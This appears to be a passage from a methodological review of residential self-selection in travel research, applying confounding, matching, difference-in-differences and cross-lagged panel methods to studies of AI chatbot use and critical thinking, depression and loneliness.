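| Northern California, 2003 | Selection model | Miles driven | 76% |
| Raleigh, North Carolina, 2006 | Matching | Miles driven, six comparisons | 48% to 98% |
| Raleigh, North Carolina, 2006 | Matching | Miles travelled by any means | 72% |
| Raleigh, North Carolina, 2006 | Matching | Time spent driving | 34% |
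| Raleigh, North Carolina, 2006 | Matching | Time spent on transit | 51% |
| Austin, Texas, 1998–99 | Selection model | Miles driven | 58% to 90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area, 2000 | Selection model | Miles driven | 83% |

Most of these figures are above half, so in most cases neighbourhoods seem to account for more of the gap than self-selection does. But the range is too wide to pick a typical figure and apply it elsewhere.

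Some of the variation is probably real. Cao's 2010 stratification study used one survey and one method and still produced 86% for strolling and 61% for walking to shops. People who want to run errands on foot may choose to live near shops, while people can stroll almost anywhere pleasant.

The share also depends on which places the researchers compare. Around Raleigh, Cao, Xu and Fan found that, compared with urban areas, it was 48% for inner-ring suburbs, 67% for outer suburbs and 84% for exurbs, the settlements beyond the suburbs. Compared with inner-ring suburbs, it was 78% for outer suburbs and 98% for exurbs. For exurbs compared with outer suburbs, it was 95%. This fits Næss's argument that people who live far out have to travel further, whatever their attitudes.

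Estimates also vary because of researchers' choices. Zhou and Kockelman, who studied Austin, first estimated that moving a randomly chosen household from an urban to a suburban or rural area would add 17.0 miles of driving a day, or 58% of the total difference of 29.2 miles. They then added one variable to their model of where people live, which was whether the household had four or more visitors on the day of the survey. The estimate rose to 20.2 miles out of a total of 22.5, or 90%. The number of visitors on one day is unlikely to explain much about why people live where they do, so an estimate that changes this much when it is added is fragile.

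The result also depends on the denominator. Bhat and Eluru, who studied the Bay Area, got 83% by dividing by a total averaged over both kinds of neighbourhood. Dividing by the total for residents of conventional suburbs alone, as the other two selection studies did, would have given 51%. Mokhtarian and van Herick recommend the average over both because the result of the other method changes with which kind of neighbourhood a researcher treats as the exposure.

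Chance also affects these estimates. Cao and Fan's study of Raleigh estimated 72%, 34% and 51% for its three outcomes, but the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 5% to 97% across the three, so the estimates are much less precise than they look.

The agreement between the estimates of 75% from matching and 76% from a selection model, both using the same Californian survey, is reassuring but could be a coincidence, since the two calculations put different quantities into the ratio. Both estimates are also hard to reconcile with the earlier analysis of that survey, in which preferences displaced neighbourhood features as predictors of miles driven. Part of the reason may be that the regression tested particular features one at a time, while matching compared whole types of neighbourhood. Taken alone, the regression would suggest that self-selection explained the driving gap, whereas the matching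 study would attribute only a quarter of the gap to it.

More flexible statistical methods have not settled the question. In *Revisiting residential self-selection and travel behavior connection using a double machine learning*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied car-owning households in Jinan, China, without the usual assumption that each factor has a straight-line relationship with driving. They attributed to self-selection about 40% of the difference in driving between households inside and outside neighbourhoods with rapid bus lines. The remaining 60% or so is well within the range of older estimates.

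### Pooling the studies

In 2017, the planning scholar Mark Stevens pooled 37 studies of compact development and driving, using *elasticities*, the percentage change in driving that goes with a 1% change in a neighbourhood feature. He compared studies that adjusted for self-selection with studies that did not. If self-selection inflates the apparent effect of neighbourhoods, adjustment should bring the elasticities closer to zero.

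Adjustment mostly did not shrink the estimated effect of compact development on driving. Ewing and Cervero (2017), in *"Does Compact Development Make People Drive Less?" The Answer Is Yes*, compared Stevens's adjusted figures with simple weighted averages of the same studies. With adjustment, the elasticity of driving strengthened from −0.15 to −0.22 for population density and from −0.01 to −0.07 for job density. Only the mix of land uses lost its effect, going from −0.07 to +0.03, which would mean that mixing shops with homes slightly increases driving.

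Stevens's comparison does not establish that self-selection usually hides the effect of neighbourhoods, because only 10 of the 37 studies adjusted for it, and they may differ from the other 27 in their cities, years and methods. Researchers chose whether to adjust, so the comparison has a selection problem of its own. Stevens acknowledged that he also had too few studies to distinguish between ways of adjusting. Ewing and Cervero, who favour compact development, wrote that they might like his results but questioned his method. Estimating the effect with and without adjustment on the same people, as the propensity-score studies do, gives better evidence of how much adjustment changes the estimate.

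The dispute was mainly about what counts as a large effect. Stevens concluded that compact development features "do not appear to have much influence on driving", and he called the density elasticity of −0.22 arguably small for policy purposes. At that elasticity, doubling a neighbourhood's density would cut driving by about 14%. Ewing and Cervero replied that the elasticity for fuel price, which critics of planning often recommend as the better tool, is only about −0.10 in the short run and −0.29 in the long run. They added that changing several features together could have quite a large effect. But they overstated the effect of distance when they wrote that an elasticity of 0.22 means halving the distance to the city centre cuts driving by 22%. The correct figure is about 14%.

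In *Compact Development Reduces VMT* (vehicle miles travelled), Nelson also used Stevens's elasticities to argue that their combined effect is important for planning. Stevens (2017) answered the commentaries in a later issue of the same journal.

### What these adjustments cannot correct

All the methods in this section adjust only for measured variables. Ordinary travel surveys record trips, income and cars but rarely attitudes, so a propensity score built from such a survey leaves attitudes out. Boer and colleagues matched people in a 1995 national American survey and found that many links between neighbourhoods and walking lost statistical significance, while a few remained significant. Those few could be effects of the neighbourhood or of preferences that the matching missed.

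Adjusting for a poorly measured trait can be nearly as misleading as not adjusting. In the earlier example, if the researcher put one student in five in the wrong ability group, the college's remaining share would appear to be 79% when it is really 20%. The balance check would not reveal the problem, because it would compare users and non-users on the same faulty measure and find them perfectly alike.

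Matching is also difficult when the two groups have very different scores. If almost everyone who wants to live in a city does so, few suburban residents will have similar scores, and most of the sample will have no match. The comparison then includes only an unusual minority. This could be a serious problem for studies of AI, because people can mostly choose whether to use a chatbot.

The timing of the survey can cause an error in the other direction. Most transport researchers measure attitudes once, after people have moved, and treat them as the attitudes that led to the move. In the earlier example of two towns, this method would give a remaining share of 38% even if the walkable town had caused the whole gap.

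Statistical control and propensity scores also assume that neighbourhoods influence travel but not the reverse, so they don't account for people who move closer to a bus route because they already take the bus every day.

Researchers in some fields can test an adjustment by running a randomised trial and a survey on the same people and comparing the results. Mokhtarian and van Herick had no such trial for neighbourhoods, so they could not check their numerator, which is the best available estimate after adjustment.

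## AI studies that compare users with non-users

Many claims that AI harms thinking or mood come from surveys that question people once and compare heavy users with light users or non-users. Most travel surveys have the same design, and researchers in both fields correct for self-selection in the same ways, usually with statistical controls and occasionally with propensity scores. Few AI studies publish raw and adjusted figures in the same units, so the share of the raw difference that remains after adjustment can often be estimated only roughly or not at all.

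### Critical thinking as people rate their own

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and concluded that frequent AI use goes with weaker critical thinking. He based his questions partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people work through problems. His participants solved no problems and instead rated themselves from 1 to 6, for example on how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Four of the eight critical thinking questions are about AI itself, such as how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools, and people who rarely use AI may find these hard to answer.

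The measure of use is also broad. "AI tools" included virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so someone who follows a streaming service's suggestions could count as a user. Participants answered the questions about AI before those about critical thinking, which could lead to the consistency bias that also affects travel interviews.

The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one of Gerlich's tables and −0.68 in another. The first table also gives correlations with education, and a simple adjustment using them would reduce the −0.49 to about −0.42. Education therefore explains little of the correlation, at least in this sample, where nearly half the people held doctorates.

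Age may explain some of the link between AI use and lower self-rated critical thinking in Gerlich's study, since the youngest participants used AI the most and rated their critical thinking lowest. He writes that his regression controls for demographic variables, but it includes only education and leaves out age, gender and occupation. People under 25 have had less time to acquire the habits he asked about, with or without AI, so leaving out age probably makes AI look more harmful than it is. Curiosity could bias the estimate in the other direction if curious people both try more AI tools and check more sources.

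Gerlich also attributes about 60% of the association to *cognitive offloading*, which means letting a device do mental work. He measured offloading in the same survey, by asking about searching Google and using a phone to remember things. If people who dislike analysing sources have always preferred quick answers, they would report more offloading, more AI use and less critical thinking, and the calculation could give the same result. His most flexible model explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking, but only 12% when he tested it on people whose answers he had not used to build it.

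In a correction published by the journal in September 2025, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The two tables are meant to describe different outcomes, critical thinking and "deep thinking activities" such as reading and debating, but they still contain the same figures for education and gender, so at least one of them is probably still wrong. The table he presents as evidence that critical thinking falls with AI use has no row for AI use. The survey supports an association between two sets of self-ratings, but not the claim that AI use reduces critical thinking.

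Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI at work, and how it affected the effort that critical thinking took. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. These reports are weak evidence of AI's effect because the workers had to imagine how hard they would have thought without it.

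The survey probably does not account for one confounder, how much a mistake would have mattered. People may trust AI mainly with routine tasks, which need little scrutiny anyway, and this would make trust seem to reduce effort more than it does. Even if every answer were accurate, less effort on a task would not mean that people had lost the ability to do it. The survey is useful evidence of how AI-assisted work feels, but it did not test anyone's unassisted skill.

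### Depression among daily users

Four studies of wellbeing have larger samples or better records of use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) and *Association of using AI tools for personal conversation with social disconnectedness outcomes* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the general adult population. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the Character.AI study that linked companionship use to lower wellbeing. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined what users of the companion chatbot Replika wrote on Reddit.

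| | People | Measure of use | Outcome | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | 20,847 US adults | How often they use AI | Depressive symptoms, from nine questions | Age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, urban or rural home |
| Hajek and colleagues | 3,270 German adults aged 18 to 74 | How often they use AI for personal conversation | Loneliness, isolation and social withdrawal | A wide range of characteristics |
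| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI | Whether they use it for companionship | Wellbeing, from six questions | Intensity and length of use, age, gender, being single |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,984 Replika users and 18,276 other Reddit users | Writing about "my Replika" | Language that sounds lonely, depressed or suicidal | Activity, vocabulary and emotional language in the previous year |

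In the American survey, 10.3% of people used AI at least daily. Of these, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else, so the odds were about 1.35 times as high among daily users. Perlis and colleagues reported an adjusted odds ratio of 1.29. On a log scale, which suits odds ratios because they multiply, about 85% of the association remained after adjustment. This share is approximate because the raw percentages come from unweighted counts, while the adjusted odds ratio is weighted to match the US population.

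Self-selection may matter more than the remaining 85% of the gap in depressive symptoms suggests, because daily users differed a lot from other people. They were younger, and 34% of them had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 18% of the rest. Younger adults generally report more depressive symptoms and richer adults fewer, so adjusting for age should shrink the gap and adjusting for income should widen it. The two adjustments therefore partly cancel out.

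The difference in symptoms was small. On a scale from 0 to 27, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI caused the symptoms, one might expect the heaviest users to have the most, though the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out that pattern. The association was significant for personal use but not for use at work or school. It was significant only between the ages of 25 and 64, but the youngest and oldest groups contained 214 and 155 daily users, so the study could have missed a similar association in those groups.

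In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson called the effects trivial and said that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which would create a gap even if AI had no effect. The gap is small, but it amounts to about five more people in every hundred having at least moderate symptoms, which would matter if AI were the cause. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, thought it equally plausible that AI use leads to depression, that depression leads to AI use, or that something unmeasured, such as social isolation, leads to both.

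Social isolation is the confounder most likely to be missing. If isolated people use AI more and are more often depressed, the estimate is too high. Perlis and colleagues mention existing psychiatric diagnoses as another possible confounder, which would probably also make the estimate too high. They ruled out the alternative that daily AI users are just people who spend more time online, because AI use was unrelated to social media use and adjusting for social media did not change the result. They accept that their findings fit depression leading to AI use as well as they fit AI use leading to depression. The association is credible, but the survey cannot support a causal claim.

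*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between overall AI use and depressive symptoms after adjustment. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had more. But these differences were tiny, and the full statistical model, including the purposes of use, explained only 5.9% of the variation in symptoms. Students may also ask AI for help with writing because they are already overwhelmed.

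### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

Researchers often use the *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, to judge whether an unmeasured confounder could explain their result. It is the minimum strength of association that the confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to create the whole observed association by itself.

The calculation uses risk ratios. Suppose a trait is *c* times as common among daily AI users as among other people, and makes depression *d* times as likely. The most it can inflate the risk ratio is:

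inflation = (c × d) / (c + d − 1)

If both links are equally strong, the E-value is the strength at which the inflation equals the observed risk ratio, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The adjusted odds ratio of 1.29 from Perlis and colleagues corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.20, since about a quarter of less frequent users had depressive symptoms. The E-value is 1.20 + √(1.20 × 0.20), or about 1.7. This means an unmeasured trait could explain the whole association if, after adjustment for the measured traits, it were 1.7 times as common among daily users and made depression 1.7 times as likely. At the lower end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 1.15, the E-value is about 1.45.

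A trait more strongly linked to depression could produce the same gap with a smaller difference between the groups. Suppose loneliness makes symptoms three times as likely, and that 20% of less frequent users and 34% of daily users are lonely. Even if AI had no effect on anyone, 31.1% of daily users would have symptoms, compared with 25.9% of less frequent users, which is the same risk ratio of 1.20.

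Differences of this size between daily users and other people are plausible. Graduate degrees were twice as common among daily users, and incomes of $100,000 or more were 1.9 times as common. The survey did not record whether loneliness was also more common among them. By comparison, a risk ratio of 10, roughly what early studies found for smoking and lung cancer, has an E-value of 19.5, and it is very hard to think of an unmeasured trait that strong.

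An E-value deals only with confounders. A result with a large E-value could still be wrong because depression leads people to use AI more, or because depressed people overestimate their use.

### People who talk to AI for company

Hajek and colleagues looked at a narrower kind of use. They counted conversations about everyday life or current events and excluded searches for information, according to *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025), written for the Hamburg research centre where two of the researchers work. People who had these conversations at least once a week were markedly lonelier, more isolated and more withdrawn than people who never did. Occasional users were only somewhat worse off. The association was particularly strong among men and younger people.

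A gradient like this could arise because very lonely people talk to chatbots more often than slightly lonely people do. Researchers often treat such a gradient as a sign of a causal effect instead, because a larger dose seems to do more harm. Reverse causation is a greater risk here than in the American survey, because people may well use chatbots to find company. A single survey cannot reliably record how lonely people were before they started, and leaving out this confounder almost certainly makes chatbots look more harmful. The survey is good evidence that loneliness and talking to AI are associated, but it cannot show that the AI use caused the loneliness.

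Zhang and colleagues compared people who used Character.AI for companionship with people who used it for other reasons, such as entertainment, and had no non-users in their sample. They measured companionship in three ways. When asked to choose their main purpose, 11.8% of users chose companionship. But 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. They also obtained 4,664 chat sessions from 237 users, 92.9% of whom had at least one conversation about companionship.

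These figures show how unreliable people's answers are when asked whether they use a chatbot for company. Still, all three measures of companionship use were associated with lower wellbeing, with coefficients of −0.48 for main purpose, −0.32 for users' descriptions and −0.27 for the share of companionship in their chats. The largest coefficient is about the same as the one for being single. The chat records make it less likely that the association comes only from how people describe themselves. However, participants reported their own wellbeing, and only once.

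The most likely missing confounder is poor mental health before people started using the platform. It could both lead them to seek companionship there and lower their current wellbeing, so leaving it out would exaggerate the harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report an association without claiming that companionship use lowers wellbeing.

### When adjustment removes part of the effect

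Adjusting for how isolated people are now does not clearly solve the problem. In another model, Zhang and colleagues added the size of each person's network of close friends and family, and the coefficient for companionship as a main purpose was −0.22 instead of −0.48. But this model also left out how intensively people used the chatbots, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much of the change was due to networks. Users who chose companionship had networks about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than other users, and each standard deviation was associated with a difference of 0.49 in wellbeing, so smaller networks account for about 0.14 of the gap. The gap would be about 0.36 without either adjustment, and about 60% of it (0.22) remains after adjusting for networks.

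As in the example of the two towns, this share is meaningful only if the small networks came first. If people saw less of their friends because they spent their evenings with a chatbot, the 0.14 is part of the chatbot's effect. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, and their accounts fit both possibilities. One started using chatbots partly to cope with loneliness, and another no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me".

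Comparing AI users and non-users who have the same marks today would hide any harm that AI had already done to the users' marks. Gerlich's regression adjusts for how often people read, solve puzzles or debate. If AI has replaced some of those activities, the regression misses part of the effect of AI use.

Adjusting for something that AI use has changed can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose that heavy chatbot use and shyness are the only causes of loneliness, that either is enough to make someone lonely, and that half of heavy users and half of light users are shy. Wellbeing starts at 70, and loneliness and shyness each lower it by 10 points. Heavy users then average 55 and light users 60, so heavy use lowers wellbeing by 5 points. Among lonely people, however, heavy users average 55 and light users, who are all shy, average 50. Adjusting for loneliness would therefore make heavy use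 appear to raise wellbeing by 5 points.

| | Shy | Not shy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | Lonely, 50 | Lonely, 60 | 55 |
| Light users | Lonely, 50 | Not lonely, 70 | 60 |

In this example, heavy use lowers average wellbeing by 5 points, and the raw gap between heavy and light users is correct because shyness is equally common in both groups. A researcher might still adjust for loneliness by comparing only lonely people. Lonely heavy users average 55, because half of them are shy. Lonely light users average 50, because they must have a reason other than heavy use to be lonely, and all of them are shy. The chatbot now appears to raise wellbeing by 5 points, because the adjustment has made shyness a confounder.

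### Matching people on their past

Yuan and colleagues came closest to adjusting only for the characteristics people had before they used a chatbot, because Reddit posts are dated. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the date of exposure, and collected everything that person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

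The study compared these users with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, about voice assistants, or about general topics such as films and cute animals. It used propensity scores to group people with similar earlier activity, vocabulary and emotional language. This reduced the largest standardised difference from 42% to 23%, which is below the study's limit of 25% but above the stricter limit of 10%, so some differences remained.

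Next they used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among users:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Comparing how much each group changed removes any constant difference between them, even an unmeasured one. For example, if Replika users have always been gloomier than film fans by the same amount, that difference is present both before and after, so it cancels out. The method assumes that without Replika the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

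The outcomes came from software trained to recognise posts that resemble those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. In the matched comparison, lonely-sounding language was 91% higher among Replika users than among users of general chatbots, and 63% higher than among people in the general forums. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 52% and 38% higher, respectively. The difference-in-differences estimates also showed significant increases in both kinds of language against every comparison group. These estimates are in different units from the matched figures, so the share of the matched difference that remains can't be calculated.

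The results for other outcomes depended on the comparison group. In the matched comparison, language suggesting anxiety was 20% less common among Replika users than among voice-assistant users, but the difference-in-differences estimate was a small, non-significant increase. The matched figures for depression ranged from 15% higher than in the general forums to 5% lower than among voice-assistant users, though the 5% difference was not significant.

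The most likely missing confounder in Yuan and colleagues' study is a recent event, such as a bereavement or breakup, that could lead someone both to download Replika and to write lonelier posts over the following year. Leaving it out exaggerates the harm. Difference-in-differences removes only differences between groups that stay constant over time, so it cannot correct for an event that happens around the time people start using Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had similar trends beforehand, but this check cannot detect such an event either.

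Replika may have caused some distress. In February 2023, early in the period the study covers, the company abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, which upset many users. Some people may have joined the forums because they were upset, so their first post would date from the loss of their companion rather than from when they started using Replika.

The study's measure of loneliness is another problem. By definition, all of a user's posts in Replika forums came after the date of exposure. Many of these posts are about companionship or missing a partner, and software trained on a loneliness forum could mistake them for expressions of loneliness. Unless the researchers excluded these posts, Replika users' measured loneliness could rise even if their feelings did not change.

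Matching may also have added to the apparent harm. The published figures appear to show that lonely language hardly changed among Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups. This pattern is expected from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more typical ones. To match Replika users, the researchers needed film fans who had sounded lonely in the previous year. Some of them had probably just had a bad year and would have sounded more cheerful in the next one anyway. Their recovery would make the Replika users, whose loneliness may have been longer-lasting, seem to get worse by comparison.

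One error could instead make the estimate too low. People may use Replika for months before they first post about it, so the "before" year may already include some of its effects. Yuan and colleagues accept that their observational study cannot establish true causality. Its dated records make it more informative than the one-off surveys, but it does not adequately support its causal claim either, because several plausible errors could each have produced much of the increase.

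## Following the same people over time

The Reddit study of Replika users compared people with their own past, as panel studies do by design. This comparison removes the effect of traits that stay the same but not of those that change. People often move house or take up a chatbot when something in their lives has just changed, so the effect of that change can be mistaken for the effect of the move or the chatbot.

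### What a before-and-after comparison removes

Suppose a researcher records how far people walk in two different years, and a liking for walking has the same effect in both. Using the earlier symbols, with a number for each year:

TB₁ = β × BE₁ + γ × X₁ + AT + ε₁

TB₂ = β × BE₂ + γ × X₂ + AT + ε₂

Here β is the effect of the neighbourhood and γ is the effect of measured characteristics such as income. AT has no number because the attitude is the same in both years, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one year from the other:

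TB₂ − TB₁ = β × (BE₂ − BE₁) + γ × (X₂ − X₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁)

Mokhtarian and Cao write this more generally as ΔTB = f(ΔBE, ΔX) + η, where Δ means "change in" and η is the change in everything unmeasured.

In the earlier example of two towns, liking walking adds 4 km a week and living in the walkable town adds 1 km. If someone who likes walking moves from the car-dependent town to the walkable one, they go from 6 km a week to 7 km. Someone who does not like walking and makes the same move goes from 2 km to 3 km. Both change by 1 km, which is the effect of the town, and the researcher can measure it without knowing whether either person likes walking.

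Now suppose that a quarter of the movers had recently come to like walking, perhaps after a health scare, and moved to the walkable town for that reason. They go from 2 km to 7 km, so the average change among all movers is 2 km, twice the town's effect. Mokhtarian and Cao warn that a change in attitude may prompt a real move. The move then comes before the change in travel but is not its only cause. Measuring attitudes at both dates would reveal that they had changed, but not whether the attitude or the address changed first.

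Mokhtarian and Cao recommend panels that include people who did not move, who serve the same purpose as the comparison groups in the Reddit study. They also note that the best interval between surveys is hard to choose and may differ from person to person. It has to be long enough for change to happen but short enough that other events don't obscure the relationship.

### Using the order of surveys

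The *cross-lagged panel model* uses the order of the surveys to judge which of two things influences the other. For attitudes and neighbourhoods, it consists of two equations:

AT₂ = a × AT₁ + b × BE₁ + error

BE₂ = c × BE₁ + d × AT₁ + error

The researcher first predicts each person's later attitude from their earlier one. If attitudes are stable, a is large. Whatever the earlier attitude does not predict counts as change, and the researcher then tests whether the earlier neighbourhood helps to predict it. If b is positive, people who lived in walkable places came to like walking more than people who started with the same attitude but lived in less walkable places.

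The lower equation treats neighbourhoods in the same way. If d is positive, people who liked walking ended up in more walkable neighbourhoods than others who started in similar neighbourhoods, which is residential self-selection. Researchers usually express b and d in standard deviations to compare them. In a study of chatbots, b could measure whether use predicts later loneliness, and d whether loneliness predicts later use.

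Unfortunately, permanent differences between people can make b and d positive when neither thing influences the other. Suppose people differ permanently in how lonely they are and how much they use chatbots, and that these permanent levels have a correlation of 0.5. In each survey, 70% of the variation in both measures comes from the permanent levels and 30% from passing ups and downs. Each measure then has a correlation of 0.70 with itself in the next survey, and use has a correlation of 0.35 with loneliness, whether the researcher compares them in the same survey or in different ones. The cross-lagged coefficient is:

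b = (0.35 − 0.70 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.35²) = 0.12

A researcher would conclude that chatbots make people lonelier and, since d is also 0.12, that loneliness leads people to chatbots. This happens because one answer about loneliness only roughly indicates a person's permanent level, and their chatbot use adds some information about it.

Researchers who study chatbots have run into this problem. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, the ordinary cross-lagged model fitted the data poorly, and the researchers suspected that it had missed long-lasting differences between students. Adding direct links from the first wave to the third improved the fit, but they added these links only after seeing the first model fail.

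### Separating stable differences from change

The *random-intercept* version of the model deals with permanent differences directly. Tao (2024), in *Linking residential mobility with daily mobility*, used it to study how often people use a means of transport and how much they prefer it. It splits each measurement into three parts:

use this year = average for everyone this year + the person's usual distance from the average + this year's departure from their usual level

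The middle part is the random intercept. Suppose people cycle three days a week on average, and one woman usually cycles five. Her usual distance is +2. If she cycles six days a week in one year while the average stays at three, her departure that year is +1. The model splits her preference for cycling in the same way and then applies the cross-lagged equations only to the departures:

departure in preference = a × last year's departure in preference + b × last year's departure in use + error

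A similar equation predicts the departure in use. The question is now whether a year in which this woman cycles more than usual is followed by a year in which her preference for cycling is stronger than usual. Keen cyclists generally both cycle more and like it more, but that no longer matters. In the example of permanent loneliness, b would fall from 0.12 to zero.

The model needs at least three waves, because two measurements cannot distinguish a permanently high level from one that fades slowly. Its results can still mislead if an outside event, such as losing a job, raises chatbot use in one survey and loneliness in the next. And if years of heavy use had already made somebody lonelier before the panel began, the model would count that loneliness as part of their usual level and miss the harm.

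### What happens when people move house

The earliest attempts asked people how their behaviour had changed, which was cheaper than running a panel. Handy, Cao and Mokhtarian surveyed Northern Californians in 2003 and analysed the reported changes in driving in a 2005 paper. In that survey, neighbourhood features stopped predicting miles driven once the researchers adjusted for preferences. But movers who had gained better access to shops and other destinations reported cutting their driving more, even after adjustment for attitudes. Cao, Mokhtarian and Handy analysed the changes with several linked equations in 2007. According to Mokhtarian and Cao, they found that self-selection mattered but that changes in the neighbourhood had separate effects on travel.

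Both analyses relied on people's memories of life before the move. Van de Coevering, Maat and van Wee (2021) note in *Causes and effects between attitudes, the built environment and car kilometres* that retrospective studies often measure only current attitudes.

More recent panels have asked people about their attitudes before and after. Van de Coevering and colleagues used the ordinary cross-lagged model, and Tao used the random-intercept version on a national Dutch survey. *Changes in mode use after residential relocation* (Schimohr, Heinen and colleagues, 2025) used a German panel and allowed neighbourhoods, attitudes and travel to influence one another.

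| | Van de Coevering and colleagues | Tao | Schimohr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 344 Dutch homeowners, of whom 57 moved | 911 Dutch movers | 661 German movers |
| Surveys | 2005 and 2012 | The year before the move, the year of the move and the year after | Before and after the move |
| Did neighbourhoods affect travel? | Yes, people drove more if they lived in less dense places or further from a station | Yes, people who moved to more suburban places drove more and used public transport less | Yes, people who moved to more urban places walked and cycled more and drove less |
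| Did neighbourhoods affect attitudes? | Yes, towards cars and public transport | Yes, towards cars, public transport and cycling | Only towards walking |
| Did attitudes affect where people lived? | No significant effect | Yes for cars and public transport, no for cycling | Only through what people looked for in a home |

All three panels support an effect of neighbourhoods on travel. Van de Coevering and colleagues found that people who lived 1% further from a railway station in 2005 drove 0.23% more in 2012, after adjusting for how much they drove in 2005. Their single-year estimates were between 0.15% and 0.21%. If self-selection had been inflating those estimates, following people over time should have produced a smaller one, but it did not. Attitudes also had a larger role in driving than the neighbourhood in the single-year analysis, but a smaller role in the panel. Schimohr and colleagues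 unexpectedly found that people who moved to more urban places used public transport less.

Van de Coevering and colleagues also showed why a panel was necessary. They fitted two models to one year's data, one in which attitudes led people to choose neighbourhoods and another in which neighbourhoods shaped attitudes. Both models fitted about equally well, so the data could not show which was right.

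### Do neighbourhoods change attitudes?

Van de Coevering and colleagues found that, over the seven years of their study, people who lived far from a station became less favourable to public transport and more favourable to cars. Attitudes in 2005 did not predict any change in where people lived. They concluded that neighbourhoods shape attitudes more than attitudes shape the choice of neighbourhood.

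There are two reasons to doubt that comparison. Only 17% of the sample moved, which left few people whose attitudes could have influenced a change of neighbourhood. The cross-lagged model also tends to assign more influence to whichever measure is more stable. Suppose neighbourhood in the first survey correlates at 0.95 with neighbourhood in the second, because most people stay put, while the same correlation for attitudes is 0.70. Suppose also that permanent differences produce a correlation of 0.30 between neighbourhood and attitude, and that neither influences the other. The model then gives a coefficient of about 0.10 from neighbourhood to attitude and 0.02 from attitude to neighbourhood, so neighbourhoods appear to have six times as much influence. Van de Coevering and colleagues allowed for measurement error in their attitude scales, which should reduce this problem, but their two surveys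 could not separate permanent differences from change.

Their study did find another kind of self-selection. People who drove more in 2005 tended to live in less dense places by 2012, but people who merely liked driving did not. This fits Bagley and Mokhtarian's view that how people already travel influences where they choose to live.

Tao's panel is better suited to the question because everyone in it moved and it had three waves. People who preferred cars before the move tended to choose more suburban places (coefficient 0.15), and people who preferred public transport chose more urban ones (−0.09). Both coefficients were smaller than those for the number of cars a household owned (0.22 to 0.27). After the move, people in more suburban places came to prefer cars more and bicycles less.

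Some of the change in preferences came through experience. When people cycled more than usual in one year, they had a stronger preference for cycling the next year, with coefficients of 0.23 and 0.20 for the two intervals. A preference for cycling did not lead to more cycling. Frequent use of public transport had a similar but weaker effect on preferences, and only after the move. The pattern was the opposite for cars, where a stronger preference in the year of the move preceded more driving a year later.

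Tao measured preference by asking which means of transport people preferred for eight purposes, such as commuting and shopping. Someone who moves next to a station may answer "train" for commuting without liking trains any more than before. The statements used by van de Coevering and colleagues, such as "car driving is fun", are closer to an attitude. This difference in measurement may help explain why Tao found changes for all three means of transport and Schimohr and colleagues found a change only for walking. The studies also differed in how much time they allowed for attitudes to change.

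Other panel studies also disagree. Tao cites a study in Beijing by Wang and Lin, which found that preferences changed after a move but found little sign that earlier preferences had influenced the move. Neighbourhoods probably change some attitudes, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend on the means of transport.

Tao also found that around a third of the movers had a job or family event in the same year, such as a new job, a birth or a separation. People who had a child in the year of the move were already driving more the year before, presumably in preparation for the birth. A researcher who compared only their travel before and after the move would treat part of this increase as their usual driving and so underestimate the effect of having a child. Tao could adjust for these events because the Dutch survey recorded them every year.

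### Loneliness before and after using chatbots

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions or seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all. Hedrih (2026) gives further details in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

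Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, lonelier people used chatbots more four months later. But greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness four months later only on the single question.

Dunn offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She regards social connection as a stable part of how people see themselves, which a few months of chatting would hardly change, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. This is plausible, but feelings that change easily also respond more to everything else in a person's life. A single question also measures less reliably how isolated people already were, so adjusting for their earlier answer removes less of the difference between them.

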